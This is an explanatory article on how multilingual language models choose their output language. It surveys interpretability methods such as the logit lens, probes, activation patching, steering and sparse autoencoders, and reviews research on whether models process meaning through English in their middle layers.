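# How multilingual language models choose the language they answer in, and whether the choice can be steered

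## The choice of language and the tools used to study it

A multilingual language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, is a neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. Users usually don't specify which language to answer in, so the model must choose. People mainly notice this choice when it goes wrong, as when a question in Arabic gets an answer in English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) named such failures language confusion in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. The choice also interests people who study the inside of neural networks, because they can vary the language of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

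### Input, requested, output and fallback language

Suppose a user puts one question to a model in three ways:

| Prompt | Input language | Requested language |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | English | English (implied) |
| 天空为什么是蓝色的？ | Chinese | Chinese (implied) |
| Why is the sky blue? Answer in Chinese. | English | Chinese (stated) |

The input language is the language of the prompt. The requested language is the one the user wants, whether or not the prompt names it. The output language is the one the model writes in. When a question in English or Chinese doesn't name an answer language, all three are normally the same, so an answer in that language doesn't show whether the model followed a request or continued in the language of the prompt. Adding the instruction "Answer in Chinese" to an English question makes the requested language different from the input language.

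Marchisio and colleagues test both situations. The language of the prompt is an implicit request in monolingual generation, while cross-lingual generation uses an explicit instruction such as "Respond in French". *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses the same two settings. Because the cross-lingual prompts are all in English, a model that is told to write Turkish but writes English may have copied the input language, or it may have defaulted to English because the signal to write Turkish was too weak. In the monolingual setting, copying the input language cannot explain an English answer to a Turkish prompt.

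A model's fallback language is the one it answers in when the signals for any other language are weak. For most current models this is English, and *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) lists falling back to English among the frequent faults of deployed systems. The fallback can also be another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models trained on a large amount of French text. Switching off components that carry the output language made German text harder for the models to predict, but not French text, at least in the two larger models. The paper concluded that French had become a "default mode" for the family. It did not include a version trained on less French for comparison, so the link to the training data remains an inference.

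When a prompt mixes languages, it is hard to infer which one the user wants in the answer. *OLA* (2026) examined English prompts with Korean embedded in them. Models answered in Korean more often as the share of Korean script grew, and they were more likely to answer in the language of the prompt's last word, whatever that word's grammatical role. Both are shallow cues to what the user wants, and developers can avoid the guesswork by naming the language in a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. Anthropic gives an example that requires French regardless of the language the user writes in. It advises developers to state the language even though Claude can detect it, because doing so improves reliability.

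### Where the choice comes from

The standard design of a language model contains no part whose job is to choose a language. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and all languages share that one vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It then appends that token to the text and starts again. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

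$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The output language is simply the language of the tokens the model produces, and no part of this product represents a language. After a Chinese question, Chinese tokens score highly because Chinese text mostly continues in Chinese.

The model also conditions each token on the earlier ones, $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$. Suppose that after "Answer in Chinese", a model gives a total probability of 0.9 to Chinese openings and 0.1 to English ones, and that each later token stays in the language of the text before it with probability 0.999. One answer in ten then starts in English, and about 95% of those are still in English 50 tokens later. A small chance of starting in the wrong language can therefore put the whole answer in that language. Consistent with this, Marchisio and colleagues found that language confusion gets worse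 at higher sampling temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) treats the points where an answer changes language as critical, and tests the effect of replacing the token there.

The statistics of running text explain only part of how a model chooses its language, because later training also affects the choice. A base model is trained to predict the next token, not specifically to answer questions. Developers then train it on example conversations and on human judgements of which answer is better, a stage called post-training. If those examples are nearly all in English, the model can learn that helpful answers are in English. Marchisio and colleagues found more language confusion in base models and in models with English-centred post-training, and less after multilingual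 fine-tuning and preference tuning.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Among the models in Srivastav's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and Qwen 3.5-27B has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer adds its results to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

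$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Unrolled over all layers, the vector at the end is the starting vector plus everything the components wrote along the way. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single component contributed to the score of a Chinese token, give or take some rescaling between layers.

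The attention step consists of attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a weight for each earlier position and copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions into the current one. Heads are the only components in the standard design that move information between positions. If the word "Chinese" in an instruction is to affect the start of the answer, one or more heads must carry the information there, either directly or through intermediate positions.

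The feed-forward step (MLP in the formula) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to write the result back. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so labeling a neuron as a language component because a few examples show it active mostly on Chinese text can be misleading.

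After the last layer, an output matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token turns the final vector into a score for each token. The first token of the answer depends on the vector at the last position of the prompt, so many experiments on language choice read or edit that vector.

### Reading a language from activations

The numbers that a model computes while processing a prompt are its activations. The logit lens, the simplest way to read them, applies the output matrix before the computation has finished:

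$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

The result is a ranking of the vocabulary at layer $\ell$, as if the model stopped there. *LinguaMap* (2026) adapts the method to language choice by joining the decoded tokens into whole words, running a language identifier over them, and adding up the probability that each layer gives to each language. Plotting these totals by layer shows where, for example, Chinese overtakes English. Barez and colleagues caution that middle layers may store information in a format that does not match the output matrix, which distorts the reading, and that a word the lens decodes may play no part in the later computation.

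A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property, such as the language of the prompt. A linear probe computes $\hat y = g(Wh+b)$ from the activations $h$, where $W$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

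A toy model makes the gap concrete. Let the activation have two coordinates, $h=(a,b)$. The coordinate $a$ is $+1$ after a Chinese prompt and $-1$ after an English one. The coordinate $b$ is $+1$ when the answer should be Chinese and $-1$ when it should be English. The vocabulary has one Chinese and one English token, and the output matrix reads only $b$:

$$P(\text{Chinese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4b}}.$$

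The probability of a Chinese answer is 98% when $b=+1$ and 2% when $b=-1$. A language probe trained on ordinary questions, where $a$ and $b$ always agree, can score 100% using only $a$, the input language. Yet flipping $a$ doesn't change the output, while flipping $b$ reverses it. For example, the prompt "Why is the sky blue? Answer in Chinese." gives $h=(-1,+1)$, so the probe on $a$ returns English but the model writes Chinese.

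Real networks show both this mismatch and its converse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions showing the objects, but changing the activations there did not affect the answer. In middle layers, probes recovered little of the count from those positions, but changing the activations flipped the answer, so a weak probe result does not prove that a position has no effect on the answer.

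Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the model. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained linear probes on 48 prompts, half on politically sensitive topics and half matched controls, in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations. The probes fitted these prompts with 100% accuracy at every layer tested, and so did probes trained to distinguish food from technology. Frank then randomly shuffled the labels 200 times, and from the third layer onward the probes still reached 100%. This is because fitting 48 labels means solving 48 equations $w\cdot h_i = y_i$ in 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution for any set of labels if the 48 activation vectors are linearly independent.

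A probe's accuracy becomes informative again when it is measured on prompts left out of training. On those prompts, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, which is chance, while probes trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models. Barez and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard called a control task, in which the experimenter trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. Frank ranks evidence from probes in four levels: fitting the training examples, generalising to new categories, changing behaviour by intervention, and analysing how interventions fail. Even a perfect score on new examples reaches only the level of generalisation.

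### Changing activations to test causes

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. To test for language, an experimenter can run the Chinese question and the English question, copy the vector at the last position of layer 15 from the Chinese run into the English one, and let the computation continue. Lasnier and colleagues measure the effect as a change in the log probability of the answer's first token $y$:

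$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{patched run}) - \log p(y \mid \text{unpatched run}).$$

If the patch raises the probability of a Chinese first token from 0.002 to 0.6, $\Delta$ is about 5.7, which means the copied vector contains something that affects the output.

A vector patched in from another run carries the topic and the task along with the language, so it is less clear what the patch supplied. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) address this by comparing several donors: a run on the same content, a run on unrelated content, and an average over many runs. If all of these switch the language equally well, the effect cannot come from the content. If only the matching donor helps, the patch has transferred content. A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the language signal may sit at other positions or in several components at once. Qian and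 Scherrer caution against taking such a result as evidence that the signal is absent.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Often, $v$ is the average activation on text in the wanted language minus the average on text in the other. Adding a large vector disturbs a model whatever the vector's direction, so Srivastav compares each language vector with a random vector of the same length. If only the language vector changes the language, the effect depends on direction as well as length. In the toy model above, adding $2\times(1,1)$ to the English state $(-1,-1)$ produces $(1,1)$ and a Chinese answer, even though the component along $a$ has no effect. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can control the output, but not that every part of the direction matters or that the model normally chooses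 the language that way.

Ablation removes a direction from a model's activations to test whether the model depends on it. For a unit direction $d$ and an average activation $\mu$, Srivastav replaces the activation $h$ with $h' = h - ((h-\mu)\cdot d)\,d$, which sets the language coordinate to its average and leaves the rest unchanged. If the output language changes, the model was relying on that coordinate, but if nothing changes, a second copy of the information elsewhere may have taken over. Barez and colleagues raise this possibility for all such removals.

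Sparse autoencoders help to find directions worth testing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_f a_f(h)\, d_f + b.$$

Each direction $d_f$ is a feature, and $a_f(h)$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one moment. The dictionary that Qian and Scherrer used for Gemma-3-4B has about 262,000 features, of which roughly 100 to 150 are active at a time. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The method can also separate the features a probe relies on into those the model uses and those it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that mattered to both a probe and the model flipped the output far more than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

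The rewriting is never exact, and the analysis misses whatever the sum leaves out. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Qian and Scherrer measured a fidelity of 0.90 to 0.96 for the Gemma dictionary but only 0.26 to 0.55 for one made for Llama-3.1-8B. Barez and colleagues point out that two training runs on the same data can also produce substantially different features. Qian and Scherrer found a direction that switches Gemma's output to English, but no set of features they tried reproduced the switch. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), however, reports that features from autoencoders trained on several languages do stabilise control of the output language if the experimenter picks suitable layers. A failure with one dictionary is therefore weak evidence against features in general.

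### Three processes called routing

Researchers use the word "routing" for three things. Language routing is the process inside a model that determines the output language. Researchers use the tools above to find where it happens and which components take part.

Expert selection occurs only in mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with many networks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* that these selections depend on the language of the text mainly in early and late layers. However, an expert that receives mostly Chinese tokens may help process Chinese input, so its selection does not establish which language the model will answer in.

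Policy selection determines whether a model responds to a recognised topic with a refusal, a slanted answer or a factual one. Frank calls this step routing and places it between detection, where the model represents the topic, and output. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) uses "policy routing" for the computation that leads from such a representation to a refusal. Frank infers the step from experiments that change a model's behaviour while leaving its representation of the topic intact, and does not claim that it sits in one module. Language routing is likewise an inferred step that need not sit in one module, whereas an expert router is an actual component with its own weights.

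A single request can involve all three. When a mixture-of-experts model refuses a harmful request in Chinese, its routers send each token to some of the experts, policy selection produces the refusal, and language routing makes it Chinese. An experiment that turns this refusal into an English one changes language routing, while one that turns it into a helpful Chinese answer changes policy selection.

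## How English and Chinese prompts are processed from the first layer to the last

A model given a question in Chinese has to produce an answer and select the language to write it in. Researchers trace both processes through the layers by giving a model the same question in several languages and comparing the activations. These comparisons suggest a rough sequence in which early layers assemble tokens into words and register the language of the text, middle layers handle meaning in a form that languages largely share, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether the middle layers are neutral between languages or in effect work in English.

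### The opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese

The most detailed account follows one question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Researchers at the company published it in March 2025 on their Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave the model three unfinished sentences with the same meaning:

| Language | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | The opposite of "small" is " | big |
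| French | Le contraire de "petit" est " | grand |
| Chinese | "小"的反义词是" | 大 |

Each prompt stops after an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer.

To trace the computation, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the feed-forward steps do with an activation. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, define it as follows for the vector $h_\ell$ that enters the feed-forward step of layer $\ell$:

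$$z_\ell=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}h_\ell+b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}),\qquad \hat m_{\ell'}=\sum_{\ell\le\ell'}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell'}z_\ell+b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'}.$$

The entries of $z_\ell$ are the strengths of the features, and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ approximates the output of the feed-forward step in layer $\ell'$. One feature can therefore contribute to many later layers. Researchers use these contributions to draw an attribution graph, which links each active feature to the later features it strengthens or weakens, and finally to the candidate answers.

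In the first few layers of Claude, features at the final quotation mark respond to the language of the context. One type is active at an opening quotation mark in French text, for example, and another at the beginning of a Chinese document. Early layers also join the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split, such as *contraire*, and activate features that represent the concept "opposite" in any language. Features at the word "small", "petit" or "小" represent small size. In the middle layers, antonym features become active at the final position and change which earlier positions the attention heads read from. Features for largeness then become active. Late layers combine the largeness features with the language features and raise the score of *big*, *grand* or 大.

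Of the 27 features that the researchers assigned to the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers pruned the less influential features, so the prompts differ more in which features strongly influence the answer than in which are active. The graphs are incomplete because a transcoder covers only the feed-forward steps. The researchers point out that it cannot show how the antonym features redirect attention.

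They then tested the graphs by replacing features in the running model:

| Part replaced | Position and depth | New features | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Final token, middle layers | Synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | The word "small", early layers | Features for heat | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Final token, first few layers | Features of another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

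The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they produced French words after the French prompt and Chinese words after the Chinese one. These features therefore supply an operation or an operand without making the answer English. In the synonym edit, the researchers set the features to six times their activation in the synonym prompt, and the answer in each language switched at about four times that activation. Because the switch required more than normal strength, the edit doesn't show how much these features contribute at their normal strength.

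The third edit bears most directly on language routing. It acts in the first few layers, before the model has computed the answer, and the later layers still produce the right word in the new language. However, no prompt includes an instruction to answer in another language, so the experiment can't distinguish a signal for the input language from one for the output language.

Languages share the middle of the computation, but English has a special position in it. The features for largeness act more strongly and directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their translations, which depend more on additional features specific to one word in one language. English quotation-mark features work mainly by suppressing other features that would hold back the English word. One of these suppressed features promotes the word for "large" in Romance languages and inhibits it in other languages,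 especially English. The researchers conclude that Claude uses multilingual representations with English as the default output.

### Feature overlap in longer texts

A single antonym is a narrow basis for a claim about language in general, so the researchers also measured overlap on paragraphs about many topics and their French and Chinese translations. For each layer they recorded the set of features active anywhere in one version, $A$, and in the other, $B$, and computed

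$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If an English paragraph and its Chinese translation each activate 300 features and share 150 of them, the overlap is 150 out of 450 distinct features, or one third. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often common to both. Features overlapped more between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

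Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) revisited these results in *Circuits Updates* in September and noticed that overlap also rises with the length of the text. One explanation is that longer texts activate more features by chance, or more features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position in the text. The other is that the model builds a fuller representation as it processes more text, and fuller representations are more similar across languages.

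To decide between these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared single sentences from paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences of a paragraph are on average as long as the first ones, so accidental activations should produce the same overlap in both places, but the last sentences overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more than the last. Both results fit a representation that becomes richer and more specific to its topic as the paragraph goes on. The test covers English and French but not Chinese, and the researchers ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting. If the effect is general, tests with short prompts, such as the one about "small", underestimate how much two languages share.

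### The dispute over whether models think in English

The dispute began with Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, 89.7% of them English and 0.13% Chinese. Because so little of the training data was Chinese, the model might translate a Chinese question into English, solve it in English and translate the answer back. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes a formal version of this idea, the Multilingual Workflow hypothesis, in which a model converts its input to English, reasons in English and switches to the target language at the end.

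Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested Llama 2 at three sizes with three kinds of prompt. A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word, such as *fleur*, for the model to translate. A repetition prompt has the model repeat a Chinese word, and a cloze prompt has it supply the word missing from a Chinese description. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation, so the logit lens gives one probability for 花 and one for "flower" at every layer.

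On the translation and cloze prompts, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply and fell again, while Chinese grew slowly, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. The largest model, which has 80 layers, went through three phases when it translated into Chinese:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | Leading language |
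|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the greatest possible uncertainty is about 15 bits, so 14 bits is close to no prediction at all. Token energy measures how far an activation $h$ points toward the vocabulary. If $u_v$ is the row of the output matrix for token $v$, its square is

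$$E(h)^2=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_v \cos^2(h,u_v)}{\operatorname{mean}_{v,w}\cos^2(u_v,u_w)}.$$

Energy is measured relative to the value for a typical token, so an energy of 20% means that the activation has much less to do with choosing the next token than a vocabulary vector would.

Because token energy stays low through the English phase, Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers operate in a "concept space". In their account, the concept of a flower lies nearer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the model saw much more English in training. The logit lens can return only vocabulary tokens, so it returns the nearest one, "flower". The English phase would then reflect a bias in where concepts lie rather than a separate translation step.

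Tokenization may strengthen the effect. On the repetition prompts, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word, while in the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones. The paper suggests that the detour through English is smaller when a language has a single token for the word.

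Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching because observing activations cannot establish that a concept is independent of language. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the activation at the last token position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

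| Layer of the patch | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

A patch at layer 12 transfers the output language but not yet the concept, so at this position the model represents Italian as the output language before it represents the concept to be translated. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order in the recall of facts.

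The patches still left two possibilities open. A model might store the concept "book" separately from its language, or it might store a German "book" and learn a separate translation for each pair of languages. Suppose the activation for a word is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$. Averaging over $k$ languages then gives

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C+z_{\ell_i})=z_C+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}.$$

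Averaging a concept's internal representation across languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language part. Dumas and colleagues averaged the representation of each concept over five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages, and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt at the word to be translated. The correct Chinese word became more probable than when they inserted a representation from a single prompt. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should have mixed them up and made the translation worse. Averaging over different prompts in one fixed pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages.

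This is good evidence for shared concepts, and it extends beyond Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. However, it covers only simple concepts. The paper did not test words tied to one language, and gives the example of the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, again argued that models work through English, this time using whole sentences. They had four models continue prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the logit lens showed the English equivalent of each generated word first. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, whose training covered 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Llama and Aya, articles, prepositions and similar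 words rarely did. So even by this measure, the models did not translate whole English sentences.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models toward topics such as animals. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language, although a fully neutral space should make all languages about equally useful. But a model that has read mostly English may represent a topic more clearly in English sentences, which would then yield cleaner vectors even for a concept that all languages share. In another experiment, they blended the activations for a question about a capital city in two languages. Accuracy stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, which fits shared concepts well, though the models tended to answer the blended questions in English.

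Much of the evidence for English in the middle layers comes from the logit lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared it with two other ways of reading the same activations. One is the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer that brings its activations into the format of the last layer. The other models each language as a cloud of points in activation space and identifies which cloud an activation resembles, without using the vocabulary.

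The methods gave different results. In Llama-3.1, for example, the logit lens still gave English a large share between the middle and three quarters of the way through the model, while the clouds already favoured the language of the prompt. The tuned lens also gave more weight to the prompt's language, possibly because its training pushes every layer toward the final output. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it because this could erase the English phase they were looking for. There is no direct observation of a model's internal language to check the methods against, and Bayazit and colleagues do not say which is right.

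A lens's output also depends on the language of the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted the same kind of lens once on English text and once on Chinese text, and applied both to Qwen3.5-9B. The two versions ranked different tokens first on 51–80% of prompts, depending on the layer. On 39 of 80 prompts, the English version ranked a Latin-script token first and the Chinese version ranked a Chinese token first, given the same activation. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this, because in Ministral-3-8B, fitting the lens on new text in the same language changed the top token on 1–10% of prompts, while changing the language did so on 64–100%.

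A reading in English is therefore weak evidence by itself, but stronger when an intervention agrees with it. Qian and Scherrer found that the logit lens and patching agreed. When the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When the target was Chinese, the probability of Chinese characters began to rise only at layer 24. They interpret the earlier change as a default to English and other major languages in Latin script, which the target language later overrides. Together with the direct links to English words in Claude, this favours the view that models use shared concepts and default to English wording, over the view that they translate fully into English and back.

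### Why the language stays readable in the middle layers

Probes can detect the language of the prompt even in the middle layers, where the model uses concepts shared across languages. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes on all 268 layers of six models to tell English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese sentences apart, using the activation at the last token of each sentence. Before the first transformer block, the probes scored about 20%, which is chance for five languages. After that block, the average for each model was between 93% and 99.8%.

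Kim and Lee see the jump as a mechanism built into the architecture, but it may have a simpler explanation. Before the first block, the last position contains only its own token, often a punctuation mark that many languages use. The first attention step then brings in information from the rest of the sentence, including obvious clues such as Chinese characters. This could produce a large jump without much language processing.

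The paper's headline accuracy of 99.8% is higher than most of its detailed results. Averaged over layers and languages, the linear probes' accuracy ranged from 85.5% for GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy for Chinese averaged 71.6% and was 59.2% in the last layer. The probes can thus identify the language far above chance throughout these models, but in some of them the signal is considerably weaker than the 99.8% figure suggests.

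Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found a similar result with Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a classifier on about 200 language varieties. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. They also took 400,000 sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French versions and computed the average activation for each language. Even in layer 8, at least 98% of sentences were closest to their own language's average.

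The second test can detect even a small language component. Averaging so many sentences largely cancels out their differences in content and leaves what sentences in the same language have in common. Since the three sets have the same content, a sentence's distances to the three averages differ mainly because of language. The result therefore does not mean that language makes up most of the activation.

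Martins and Dunn also used sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana*. When they put a clearly Portuguese sentence before an ambiguous one, the ambiguous sentence's activations moved toward Portuguese, so the model carries over language information from the context. But a Chinese question can already be identified as Chinese from its characters.

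A sentence and its translation can have very similar activations even when a probe separates the two languages perfectly. Suppose each activation vector has 100 coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the two vectors differ only on the coordinate that marks language. Their cosine similarity is $(99-1)/100=0.98$, but a probe on that coordinate identifies the language every time. Martins and Dunn accept that shared concepts may exist alongside the language information they found, and suggest that layers differ in how strongly they express language.

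A small calculation shows how an English reading fits into this picture. Let $t=+1$ mark a Chinese prompt and $t=-1$ an English one, and let a variable $g$ grow from 0 in the middle layers to 1 in the last. The scores of two candidate words are

$$s(\text{flower})=5-2gt,\qquad s(\text{花})=3+2gt.$$

In the middle, where $g=0$, "flower" scores 5 and 花 scores 3 for either prompt. If these are the only two words to choose from, the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 88%, even though a probe could read $t$ without error. In the last layer, a Chinese prompt gives "flower" a score of 3 and 花 a score of 5, so 花 has a probability of 88%, while an English prompt gives "flower" 99.8%. With no language signal ($t=0$), "flower" gets 88%, so English is the default.

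In this toy model, the language signal doesn't affect the logit lens output until the late layers use it. Evidence from two real models is consistent with this. Editing Claude's early language features changed the language of the answer, so later layers depend on those features. In Llama 2, Dumas and colleagues could change the output language without changing the concept.

### How the training mixture changes the middle layers

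If English is the default because it dominates the training data, models trained on a different mix of languages should have different defaults. Developers rarely publish each language's exact share of the data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated these shares by letting models generate random text and identifying its language, and found that the widely used open-weight models were strongly skewed toward English.

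Japanese models offer a comparison with known shares. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, studied three models with 13 billion parameters each:

| Model | Training data | Language in the middle layers when the answer is Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2 with further training on 90% Japanese text | English and Japanese |
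| LLM-jp | half English, half Japanese | mainly Japanese |

When answering in a third language, LLM-jp leaned toward the closer of its two main languages, Japanese for Chinese and English for French. A single fixed pivot would not produce this pattern. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so similar writing may contribute to it, although the researchers chose test words whose written forms differ.

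The language that the logit lens shows in the middle layers may also influence the content of the answer. Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese when the Japanese school year begins. They report that on questions like this, where the answer depends on the country, the middle layers leaned toward an answer from the culture of the internal language. Later layers shifted toward the answer that suits the target language, in this case April.

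Ready-made models differ in more than their language mixture, however. Harrasse and colleagues therefore trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English from 90% down to an equal 20% and used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of all five languages. They also trained a model on equal parts of the other four languages with no English at all. For each feature $f$ they measured how evenly it was active across the five languages:

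$$H(f)=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l(f)\log p_l(f),$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language $l$. A feature that is active only in Chinese scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score rose from the early layers to the middle and fell toward the end, whatever the share of English. The model without English followed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. The middle layers can therefore become shared across languages without English or any other dominant language. Depth seems to matter, because models with only four layers did not show the pattern. The 12-layer models were small, with about 178 million parameters, but the larger Llama-3.2-1B behaved similarly.

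A larger share of English did increase the overlap between other languages' language-specific features and those of English, from 77% to 84%. The dominant language also had fewer features that are active on a large proportion of its tokens, which Harrasse and colleagues take as a sign that a default language needs less explicit marking. In the late layers, such frequent features help determine the output language. Switching off one language's frequent features and adding another's moved the new language's words up the ranking, but a fully correct answer usually took further changes.

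Post-training appears to change the readings much less than pretraining does. Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning, which often relies on English examples, to pull the middle layers toward English, but they found only small differences between base models and their tuned versions. In Apertus-8B, a model with broad multilingual training, the readings changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of the way through pretraining.

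*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that adding English to the training data did not necessarily make a model worse in other languages, as long as the data still contained enough multilingual text. The language that a lens shows in the middle layers is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles Chinese.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, ran English and Chinese Wikipedia sentences through several models. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, English tokens dominated the middle layers when the text was Chinese. Among models trained heavily on Chinese, Baichuan-2 most clearly reversed this pattern, with middle layers closer to Chinese when the text was English. BLOOM, which had a relatively balanced training mixture, showed no clear internal language, and its nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning.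 English and Chinese translations still had similar activations in BLOOM's middle layers, so its languages share a space that the logit lens cannot decode into meaningful words.

The evidence on Qwen is less consistent. *Getting More from Less* (2024) applied the logit lens to Qwen1.5 and found no English phase in the middle layers. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied it to Qwen-3 at the start of the model's written reasoning. It found many Chinese tokens in the layers, but Qwen-3 also shifted to English earlier than a Japanese-adapted Swallow model did. The paper describes such readings as suggestive, not causal. In Qwen3.5-9B, the apparent script often depended on the text used to fit the lens, which adds to the doubt about these readings.

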